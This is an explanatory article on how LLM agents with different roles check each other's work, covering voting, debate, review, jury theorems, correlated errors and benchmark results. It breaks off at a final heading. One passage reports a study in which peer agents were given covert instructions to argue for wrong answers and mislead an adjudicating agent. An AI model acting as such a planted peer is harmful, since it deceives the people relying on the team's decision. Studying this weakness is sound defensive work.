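# How LLM agents with different roles check each other's work by voting, debate and review

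## How agents with different roles check one another

A language-model agent is a large language model with its own instructions, its own context (the text it can see) and sometimes tools, such as a terminal for running code. Developers often assign several agents different roles on the same job. For example, one writes a program, another writes tests for it, and a third criticises the result, in the hope that one agent will catch another's mistakes. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that designers have tailored such roles mainly to software development and text summarization. The practical difficulty is reaching one decision about the program when the agents produce different kinds of output.

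### Four agents and one function

Take a small task. A user wants a Python function that drops the single highest and the single lowest score from a list and returns the mean of the rest, or 0 if the list has fewer than three scores. The writer returns this:

```python
def trimmed_mean(scores):
    kept = sorted(scores)[1:-1]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

The tester works from the same request and returns five assertions, which are statements that must hold when the code runs:

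```python
assert trimmed_mean([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert trimmed_mean([5, 5, 5, 5]) == 5
assert trimmed_mean([10, 0, 4, 6]) == 5
assert trimmed_mean([7, 9]) == 0
assert trimmed_mean([1, 1, 4, 9, 9]) == 4
```

The reviewer reads the function and returns a critique, which is a free-text description of what is wrong with it. The critique contains two findings (specific alleged defects), that the function crashes on short lists and that it reorders the caller's list. The critic reads the critique and disputes the second finding, because Python's `sorted` makes a new list and leaves the original unchanged.

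The critic is right about that, and the reviewer is right about the crash, but their outputs can't yet be counted as votes because they don't answer the same question. The reviewer's two findings are not two votes against the code, since one is false and a single real defect would be enough to reject it. The critic objected to a sentence in the review, which doesn't mean it approves the function. The tester has given no opinion of the function, and nobody has run the assertions. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had the same problem in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They left majority voting out of their comparison on factual tasks, such as writing biographies, because the responses were "not easily comparable".

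### Making the outputs comparable

The most direct remedy is to run the outputs against each other. A script runs the function on each assertion, and three pass and two fail. The assertion about `[7, 9]` fails because of the crash, which is a real bug. The last assertion fails because the tester misread the request. It dropped both 1s and both 9s, but the user asked to drop one of each, which gives about 4.67. The script can't tell which failure comes from the function and which from the test. After the writer fixes the crash, the incorrect assertion still fails, and a writer told to make every test pass may then break a correct function.

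Wrong tests are common enough to matter. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests written by GPT-4 were 89.6 percent accurate on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, and 91.4 percent accurate on MBPP, a similar set. Execution also cannot check the critique or the critic's objection, because English text cannot be run. When there are several candidate programs, a script can also compare them by grouping those that behave alike on the same inputs (execution agreement).

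Alternatively, every checker can give a verdict on one shared artifact. The artifact is the thing under examination, here the function, and a verdict is a judgement in a fixed form such as accept or reject. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, built a system on this idea. A model proposes several solutions to a problem. A set of verifiers, each with a narrow job such as checking the mathematics or the unit conversions, then answers True or False for each solution. The score of a solution $o$ is its share of approvals,

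$$\text{score}(o) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v=1}^{m} b_v(o),$$

where $m$ is the number of verifiers and $b_v(o)$ is 1 if verifier $v$ approves and 0 if it does not. The solution with the highest score wins. They preferred True or False to finer scores because scoring models with different training use different numerical scales, so that a 0.7 from one may mean less than a 0.5 from another.

A tally of this kind does not record which question each verdict answered. Lifshitz and colleagues describe five verifiers examining a wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem. Three caught the mistake. One verifier that answered without working through the steps missed it. The unit-conversion checker also approved the solution, because the problem had no units to convert. Its answer to its own narrow question was correct but still counted as a vote for a wrong solution. The critic in the example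 would likewise approve a faulty function if its only job were to confirm that the function leaves the caller's list alone. The tally also omits the reasons for each verdict, so a writer who learns only that three checkers rejected the function does not learn about the problem with short lists. The count may also overstate the evidence, since models tend to be wrong on the same items (correlated errors).

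The remaining option is an adjudicator, an agent that reads everything the others produced and makes the final decision. It can weigh different kinds of output against each other. Given the request, it can throw out the bad assertion, drop the finding that the critic refuted, and tell the writer only to handle short lists. The drawback is that the outcome now depends on one agent, and the way the material is presented can sway that agent.

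In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how easily peers can mislead an adjudicator. They gave one agent a question and the opinions of five peers, some of which had covert instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but accuracy collapsed once there were three. When all five were misleading, the accuracy of one model, Gemma3 12B, fell below 10 percent. With only one misleading peer, a longer argument for the same wrong answer did more damage than a short one. Because the adversaries were planted and most of the models were small or are now old, the results are weak evidence of how often an honest team misleads its adjudicator, though a reasoning model showed a similar weakness. Tillmann notes that the adjudicator may also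 have much more to read as a team grows. When all agents talk to one another and a final judge receives the whole record, the amount the judge must read grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Voting, debate and review

In voting, each agent answers the same question or judges the same artifact without seeing the others' answers, and doesn't revise its answer afterward. An ordinary program then combines the answers, usually by choosing the most common one. Some versions weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence. Tillmann describes one that first corrects for the models' habitual overconfidence, with slightly better results.

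Debate also starts with separate answers, then adds an exchange. In Du and colleagues' procedure, a program copies the other agents' answers into each agent's context and asks that agent for an updated response. Each agent therefore sees only the answers the others gave in the previous round. The exchange can repeat, and most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds. With larger groups, a model first summarises the answers so that they fit in the context. The agents usually end up agreeing, but Du and colleagues saw some debates settle on wrong answers that the agents confidently affirmed. If the agents still disagree after the last round, some systems take a vote and others use an adjudicator.

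Review is less symmetrical than voting or debate, because one agent makes the artifact and another examines it and returns a verdict, a critique or a corrected version. The reviewer normally sees the artifact and the original request, and the first agent then sees the review. Designers differ on how much else the reviewer should know. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents for analysing particle-physics data in which the code reviewer has no memory of earlier exchanges. It compares the program with the task description, states whether the program meets the requirements, and adds detailed feedback. The coder may then rewrite the program or report back to the agent that requested it.

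Real systems often combine voting, debate and review. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes and tests a design called MARS, in which three reviewers judge a solution without seeing one another's reviews. Each returns accept or reject, a confidence score and a justification, and names the error if it rejects. A meta-reviewer, acting as adjudicator, reads the solution and all three reviews and decides. If it rejects the solution, the author agent revises it and the reviewers start again, for at most two rounds. The paper's own method includes a debate within the review. A reviewer writes a review, a critic challenges it, and the two exchange text for up to five rounds. The main agent edits the code only after they have settled on a review.

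### A vote, a veto or advice

The same critique can have very different effects depending on the checker's authority. A checker with a vote adds its verdict to a total, while one with a veto can block the artifact on its own. If the checker can only advise, the writer or a separate rule determines the outcome, and the critique can be ignored.

GitHub is a website where programmers store and review code. Its *Pull request reviews* lists three decisions a reviewer can make about a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase. "Comment" gives advice. "Approve" is a vote if the project requires a certain number of approvals. "Request changes" is close to a veto. According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, if a collaborator with write access requests changes, the pull request has to wait until the same collaborator approves it. Owners and administrators can go ahead anyway if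 that reviewer has left the organisation or is unavailable.

By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, leaves comments that do not count toward a pull request's required approvals, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review*. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that administrators could turn on a setting that lets Copilot's approvals count. Administrators can limit this to certain file paths, and any new commit cancels Copilot's earlier approval.

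Giving a checker a veto is dangerous when the checker is wrong. In *ExecuGraph*, Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) report that a confident but mistaken reviewer suppressed correct code during early development of their six-agent coding system. They then limited the reviewer to an advisory role. It still lists possible failures and rates their severity, but execution alone now determines whether a program passes. They also cite a benchmark of AI judges in which rewording the instructions without changing their meaning flipped between 8.5 and 61.3 percent of coherence judgements, depending on the model.

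*Think Before You Act* (2026) limits how often a check can veto an action that writes data. The check can reject an agent's proposed action twice, each time explaining the problem and asking for another proposal. The third proposal goes through unchecked. Vetoes therefore can't block the agent indefinitely, but an error that remains after two rejections gets through.

Some reviewers can go further and replace the artifact with their own version. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested this with a reviewer that checked a proposed choice among seven policy options. The rule was to respect a limit protecting one party first, and then seek the best overall result. When the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, each of two small open models replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. Ali also applied the same written reviews but let a recommendation take effect only if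 the review showed, with figures a program could check, that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. This kept all 96 correct proposals.

As Ali points out, that perfect score follows from the rule itself, because a correct proposal breaks no limit, so the 85 is the informative number. On a second set of tasks, reviewers could often improve proposals that respected the limits but were not the best available. The stricter regime blocked those improvements, which lowered the share of optimal choices in such cases by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Giving reviewers an explicit option to leave the proposal alone did not reliably stop them from replacing correct proposals. In a further test with that option, Qwen3-8B kept all 48 correct proposals, while Mistral-Small-24B replaced every one.

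### The teams of 2023

Multi-agent debate in its present form dates from a May 2023 paper by Du and colleagues. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate as a way for people to supervise powerful AI, with agents arguing and a human judging. The 2023 version has no human judge, and its agents are mostly copies of one model answering the same question. In the experiment that came closest to using roles, Du and colleagues told the agents to behave like a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, which raised accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 71.1 to 74.2 percent.

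Coding teams with a division of labour followed within months. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) set up a miniature software company with a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Agents worked in pairs through design, coding and testing, with one giving instructions and the other responding with solutions. The design conversations produced text, such as a description of what the program should do. The programmer then wrote the code, the reviewer read it and suggested changes, and the tester worked from the errors that appeared when it ran. A conversation ended when the pair agreed, when two revisions in a row left the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The roles seemed to matter, since the share of programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 percent when Qian and colleagues took the role descriptions out of the prompts.

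Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) were wary of free conversation, so they had the agents in *MetaGPT* exchange documents. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design that listed files and defined interfaces, and a project manager divided up the tasks. An engineer then wrote the code, and a quality-assurance engineer wrote test cases. Every document went into a shared pool, and each role took what it needed. In the first versions, agents checked the code by reading it and missed errors, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer write and run unit tests as well, with up to three retries. Whether the engineer could move on then depended on a test run, although the engineer had written those tests for its own code.

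Huang and colleagues split those two jobs between a programmer, which writes the code, and a test designer, which writes ordinary cases, edge cases and very large inputs from the task description alone. The "test executor" is a Python script with no language model in it. It runs the tests and sends failing code back to the programmer with the error messages, until the code passes every test and goes to the user or the attempts run out. The test designer never sees the program because, they argue, tests written straight after the code in the same conversation are biased by it. Not all pipelines take this precaution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a pipeline of architect, coder, tester and reviewer in which the tester receives the finished code and writes tests for it.

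Commercial products have largely replaced the miniature company of agents with a simpler design. Qiu and Gill write that many production coding agents have converged on one main agent that calls subagents for particular jobs, much as it would call any other tool. When a subagent reviews work in such a system, the main agent decides what to do with its findings unless someone builds in a stronger rule.

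## What theory says about combining verdicts

When several checkers have each accepted or rejected the same artifact, a rule has to combine their verdicts into one decision. The theory of such rules is far older than language models, and much of it was developed for juries, expert committees and medical records. It applies to agents wherever a verdict can be right or wrong. Its most optimistic result is for judges who all answer the same question and make mistakes independently.

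### Independent judges of equal skill

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, analysed a group that chooses between two options by majority. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, has two assumptions. Every judge is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the (odd) number of judges grows, and it approaches certainty. For $n$ judges the chance is

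$$P_n = \sum_{j > n/2} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If three judges are each independently right 80 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such judges it is right 94.2 percent of the time, and with nine, 98.0 percent. Voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. For example, three judges who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

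When there are more than two options and the most common answer wins, each judge only has to pick the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, even if that is less than half the time.

### Judges of unequal skill

Real panels mix strong and weak judges. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that the majority verdict of a very large group of independent judges still approaches certainty if their average accuracy stays above one half. In a panel of three, however, weaker judges can lower accuracy. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other two are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 79.2 percent of the time, so the panel would do better to rely on the strongest judge alone.

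Or it could weight the votes. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a rule that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982. It gives judge $i$, who is right with probability $p_i$, the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

and the side with the greater total weight wins. No other rule makes fewer errors if the judges are independent and the artifact is as likely to be correct as defective before anyone looks at it. The reason is short. For any pattern of verdicts, the best decision is whichever state of the artifact makes that pattern more probable. Independence means that the judges' probabilities multiply, so each approval multiplies the odds that the artifact is correct by $p_i/(1-p_i)$ and each rejection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weighted votes. If correct artifacts are more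 common than defective ones, the log of those starting odds goes into the sum as well.

In the panel of three, the strong judge has a weight of 2.20 and the weak ones have 0.41 each. Six weak judges would all have to agree to overrule the strong one. A judge who is right exactly 50 percent of the time gets no weight, and one below 50 percent gets a negative weight, so its approval counts as a reason to reject.

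Finding $p_i$ is difficult. A judge that was right on all five of its test cases would get an infinite weight. For short track records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the observed share of right answers minus one half. This weight stays finite, but it cannot exploit a single highly competent judge. A model's stated confidence may not be a substitute for a track record. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers per question from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The model's own estimates of whether answers were true did slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Giving more influence to groups of answers that agreed among themselves worked better, but it raised accuracy only from 40.7 percent under plain majority to 42.2 percent.

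A judge's approvals and rejections can also differ in how much evidence they provide, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent would be 6.25 times as likely to reject an invalid item as a valid one (0.25/0.04), but only 1.28 times as likely to approve a valid item as an invalid one (0.96/0.75). If such judges were independent, it would take eight approvals to outweigh one rejection, but a simple majority vote counts approvals and rejections equally.

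### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to obtain weights of this kind without a set of artifacts whose true state is known. They were working with patient records, where several observers note the same fact and nobody has the true answer.

A simplified case shows why this is possible at all. Three independent judges, A, B and C, give verdicts on many patches, and each is equally accurate on good and bad patches. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree with probability $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. Write $q = 2p - 1$ for a judge's margin over guessing. Twice the agreement rate, minus one, then equals $q_A q_B$. If A and B agree on 74 percent of patches, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32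 and 0.24. Hence

$$q_A^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

which gives $q_A = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 90 percent for A. B comes out at 80 percent and C at 70 percent. Nobody had to know which patches were good, although taking the positive root assumes that the judges beat guessing.

The full model gives each judge a table of error rates, known as a confusion matrix, in which $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ is the probability that judge $m$ gives verdict $j$ when the truth is $k$. With two verdicts this comes down to two numbers, how often the judge rejects defective artifacts and how often it rejects correct ones. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization or EM, alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out for language models that label data. The first step takes the current error rates as given and works out how probable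 each true state is for each item $i$:

$$\Pr(y_i = k \mid \text{verdicts}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{m} \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the overall share of items in state $k$ and $z_{im}$ is judge $m$'s verdict on item $i$. The second step takes those probabilities as given and re-estimates the error rates:

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} \Pr(y_i = k \mid \text{verdicts})}{\sum_i \Pr(y_i = k \mid \text{verdicts})}.$$

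It also resets $\pi_k$ to the average probability of state $k$ across all items. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. Majority votes can supply the first guess.

Suppose half of all patches are defective. By the current estimates, A rejects 80 percent of defective patches and 10 percent of correct ones, B rejects 60 and 20 percent, and C rejects 50 and 30 percent. If A and B reject a patch and C accepts it, the two products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 for "defective" and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.007 for "correct". The patch is therefore defective with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.007) = 0.945. In the second step, A's rejection counts as 0.945 of a caught defect and 0.055 of a false rejection.

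The method finds a local optimum, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of that solution is hard to characterise in general. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model also assumes that a judge behaves the same way throughout, that its verdict depends on the item only through the item's true label, and that judges err independently given that label. An extension called GLAD relaxes the second assumption by giving each item a difficulty and each judge an ability. For agents, the independence assumption causes the most trouble.

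### When judges share their mistakes

Agents' errors can be correlated even if the agents never read each other's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise, because judges who never communicate may still rely on the same misleading evidence or the same habits of thought. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) lists causes of correlated errors specific to language models, including shared pretraining and anchoring on the same prompt.

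How much does a panel lose? Let $e_i$ be 1 if judge $i$ is wrong about an artifact and 0 if it is right. Give every $e_i$ the same variance $v$, and let $\varphi$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The share of $k$ judges who are wrong is the average of the $e_i$. Its variance adds up $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, each of which averages $\varphi v$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k v + k(k-1)\varphi v}{k^2} = \frac{v\,[1+(k-1)\varphi]}{k}.$$

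With $n$ independent judges the variance would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

For nine judges at $\varphi = 0.4$, this is 9/4.2, or about 2.1 votes. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\varphi$, so adding judges at $\varphi = 0.4$ never takes the panel past 2.5 votes.

| Judges | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.4 | φ = 0.7 |
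|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Limit | none | 10 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it in 1965. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly concluded that a set of dependent forecasts or other estimates is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to panels of language models and found an average correlation close to the 0.4 in the example. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. When some pairs are much more strongly correlated than others, Kohli's alternative divides $k$ by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which gives the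 same answer as Kish's formula when the correlations are equal.

An effective number of 2.1 describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, but it does not by itself give the majority's accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, calculate that accuracy with a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability $q$ that a judge gets it right, drawn from a beta distribution with mean $p$, and the judges are independent once $q$ is fixed. The more $q$ varies between items, the more often the judges are right or wrong together. With $p = 0.8$ and a correlation of 0.4, a majority vote is right 82.5 percent of the time with three judges and 84.0 percent with nine, which is still below the 89.6 percent for three independent judges. When Yang and colleagues sampled verdicts repeatedly from one model, the beta-binomial calculation was within two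 percentage points of the majority's actual accuracy every time, whereas the formula for independent judges was typically off by eight or nine.

Two panels with the same average correlation $\varphi$ can differ in how often their majorities are right. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one model of equally skilled jurors, positive correlation lowers the jury's accuracy and that adding jurors can reduce accuracy until the jury passes a certain size. He also found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on accuracy.

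Shared mistakes also limit how accurate a large panel can be. Suppose nine patches in ten are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 90 percent of the time. The tenth depends on a request that most judges misunderstand, so each judge is right about it only 20 percent of the time. A single judge is then right about 83 percent of all patches, and a majority of three about 88.5 percent. As more judges are added, the panel's accuracy approaches 90 percent, because the majority becomes nearly always right about the straightforward patches and nearly always wrong about the others.

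Debate gives the agents common information, which makes their errors more alike, so it helps only if it also makes each agent more accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, debate can usually be expected to do so among people. But one theorem about language models treats an agent's belief during debate as a martingale, meaning that discussion on average moves it neither towards the truth nor away from it.

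More sophisticated ways of combining votes can't do much about correlated errors. If three of five judges share a blind spot, they agree with one another, and the Dawid-Skene procedure therefore estimates that they are highly accurate. On one of Kohli's datasets, the nine-model majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent for Dawid-Skene and 72.2 percent when judges were weighted by their accuracy on items with known answers. On another dataset, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent, but the best single judge got 91.2 percent.

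### Specialists and the number of objections

So far every judge has answered the same question, but agents with different roles often answer different ones. Suppose four reviewers examine a patch that builds a database query from text typed by users. The security reviewer notices that an attacker could insert commands into the query and rejects the patch. The reviewers for speed, style and documentation find nothing wrong and approve it, so under majority rule the patch is merged by three votes to one.

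Majority rule suits interchangeable judges because when one judge alleges a defect, each approval from the others is evidence against it. The style reviewer's approval is not evidence against a security flaw, since it would have approved the patch with or without the flaw. The same is true of the unit-conversion checker that approved a wrong mathematics solution with no units in it. Its approval has no weight because it leaves the odds of that error unchanged.

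One weight per reviewer won't fix this, because the weights would have to differ by type of defect. The security reviewer misses most defects of other kinds, so its overall accuracy may be poor, and a rule based on overall accuracy would discount its objections about security too. Dawid-Skene has the same problem if its only labels are "correct" and "defective", because it assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to catch any defective patch.

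A simpler approach is to change how many objections it takes to reject a patch. Suppose four independent reviewers each reject 60 percent of defective patches and 10 percent of correct ones. If one objection is enough, a defective patch gets through only when all four miss it, so the panel rejects 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97 percent, of defective patches. It also rejects 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent, of correct ones. If all four must object, the panel rejects 0.6⁴, or 13 percent, of defective patches and 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, of correct ones. The last two columns below show the results of each rule for 100 patches, 10 of which are defective.

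| Objections needed to reject | Defective patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Defects caught, of 10 | False rejections, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Any of four | 97% | 34% | 9.7 | 31.0 |
| Two of four | 82% | 5.2% | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| Three of four (majority) | 48% | 0.37% | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| All four | 13% | 0.01% | 1.3 | 0.01 |

Requiring two objections catches more defects than a single reviewer does and falsely rejects fewer correct patches. Requiring a majority catches fewer defects than a single reviewer does, because each reviewer misses 40 percent of them. Requiring one objection instead of two catches about 1.5 more defects but adds about 26 false rejections, which is worthwhile only if a missed defect is more than about 17 times as bad as a false rejection. Requiring only one is easier to justify where a rejected patch merely gets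 a second look, and harder where a writer would "fix" code that was already right. All these differences depend on the reviewers' verdicts being independent. Four reviewers who always gave the same verdict would catch 60 percent of defects and falsely reject 10 percent of correct patches under every rule.

The choice of voting rule matters much more when the reviewers are specialists. Suppose the rates stay the same, but only the security reviewer can see the security flaw, and the other three each reject the patch 10 percent of the time for unrelated and mistaken reasons. Under majority rule, the panel now rejects 1.7 percent of patches with that flaw. If any one objection is enough, it rejects 71 percent. It also still rejects 34 percent of correct patches, so a panel of specialists with vetoes needs members who rarely object without cause.

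Jain and colleagues tested thresholds between these extremes on their 14 judges. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2 percent under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. They used human labels to help choose the threshold, and their aim was to estimate how often each feedback-writing model was right, so their result does not show that four is the best threshold for other tasks. Even this rule missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback, because a threshold cannot catch errors that hardly any judge objects to.

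They also found that almost 10 percent of the verdicts were missing or unusable, a problem the theory leaves out. A rule that counts objections in effect treats a missing verdict as an approval, whereas a rule that counts approvals treats it as a rejection. Missing verdicts therefore made the rule that required ten approvals do slightly worse than the objection-counting rule, though the two can look equivalent on paper.

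### Two criteria and one merge decision

Splitting a decision into criteria seems to solve the specialists' problem, since everyone can then see what each verdict is about. It brings a difficulty of its own when several reviewers rule on every criterion. Suppose a team merges a patch if, and only if, it fixes the bug and is also secure. Three reviewers give these verdicts:

| | Fixes the bug? | Secure? | Merge? |
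|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, yet the outcome depends on what they vote on. If they vote on the criteria, they find by two to one each time that the patch fixes the bug and is secure, so the team should merge it. But if they vote directly on the decision, they reject the patch, also by two to one. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, where separate majorities may find that a contract was valid and that it was breached, while most of the judges find the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it can also arise under voting rules other than majority voting.

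Their theorem covers two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, $P$ and $Q$, along with "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they accept). The group's judgments should have the same properties. List and Pettit then place three conditions on the rule that combines them:

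- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, and the group's verdict on each depends only on the individual verdicts on that proposition.

No rule satisfies all three and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments. Most of the proof is in the table above, where two reviewers accept "fixes the bug", two accept "secure", and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity mean that propositions with equal support get equal treatment, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both", which implies "fixes the bug", a proposition it did not accept. List and Pettit extend the proof to any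 odd number of people. For even numbers, they build a tie between "both" and "not both", where equal treatment again prevents the judgments from being both complete and consistent.

Every solution gives up one of the requirements. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that an odd-sized panel can vote on every proposition without contradicting itself if the reviewers can be arranged in a single order where, on each proposition, everyone who votes yes is on one side and everyone who votes no is on the other. The middle reviewer then agrees with every majority, so the group's verdicts match that reviewer's own consistent views. But nobody can guarantee that reviewers' opinions will fit such an order. A team can also drop anonymity and give one member authority to decide, as systems with an adjudicator do. Or it can require larger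 majorities and leave some questions unanswered. With $k$ propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, requiring support from more than $(k-1)/k$ of the group rules out contradictions. In the example, $k$ is three and every winning side has exactly two thirds, so the team would decide nothing.

The most common solution is to give up systematicity, so that the group votes on some of the questions and derives the answers to the rest. It can vote on the criteria and derive the merge decision from the results, or it can vote only on whether to merge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's rule of thumb is to vote on the questions the judges are competent to answer, which in code review will often be the criteria.

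Suppose three independent reviewers each judge two criteria with 80 percent accuracy, and their errors on one criterion are independent of their errors on the other. If a patch meets both criteria, voting on each criterion merges it 80 percent of the time (0.896²), and voting on the decision merges it 70 percent of the time. If the patch fails exactly one criterion, voting on each criterion wrongly merges it 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.9 percent for voting on the decision. Voting on the decision is more cautious, but it can reject a patch when no single reason for rejection has majority support, which leaves the writer with nothing definite to fix.

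The dilemma disappears if each criterion belongs to a single specialist, because there are then no rival majorities to reconcile. The team merges the patch when every specialist is satisfied, so any single objection is again enough to block it. The drawback is that nobody can outvote a specialist who is wrong about its own criterion.

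## Experiments on voting and debate when all agents answer the same question

When every agent answers the same multiple-choice question or mathematics problem, a program can count their answers directly. Researchers can then run the same agents with and without discussion and compare how many questions they get right each way.

### Voting with and without debate

Debate systems usually end with a vote, so when they beat a single agent, the gain may come from the discussion or just from having several answers to count. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects. They gave five copies of one small model the same question and compared a majority vote on the first answers with the results of two, three or five rounds of debate. In full debate, each agent reads all the others' latest answers, and in sparse debate it reads only some. In centralised debate, one agent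 collects the answers and writes the updated response for each round.

The seven benchmarks had between 100 and 300 questions each. They covered arithmetic expressions, school word problems (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA), and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts (HH-RLHF). The table gives the percentage correct after two rounds of debate. All rows except the last are for Qwen2.5-7B.

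| | One agent | Full debate | Sparse debate | Centralised debate | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 43.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.4 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 55.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 85.7 | 83.0 |
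| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 49.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| Average, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 65.5 | 76.9 |
| Average, Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 60.9 | 72.4 |

Voting without debate has the best average for both models, but its lead with Qwen comes entirely from the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, Qwen averages 70.3 percent with full debate and 69.1 percent with voting. Llama averages 64.7 percent with full debate and 66.1 percent with voting on those five. With so few questions, differences this small could be due to chance. Longer debates did not help. Qwen's average with full debate fell from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 percent after five.

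Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may result from how programs extracted the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to GSM8K with the method from Du and colleagues' debate paper, debate scored 75.3 percent and voting 67.0 percent. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 percent and voting 94.0 percent. The first method had missed correct answers in the text and marked them wrong.

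### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

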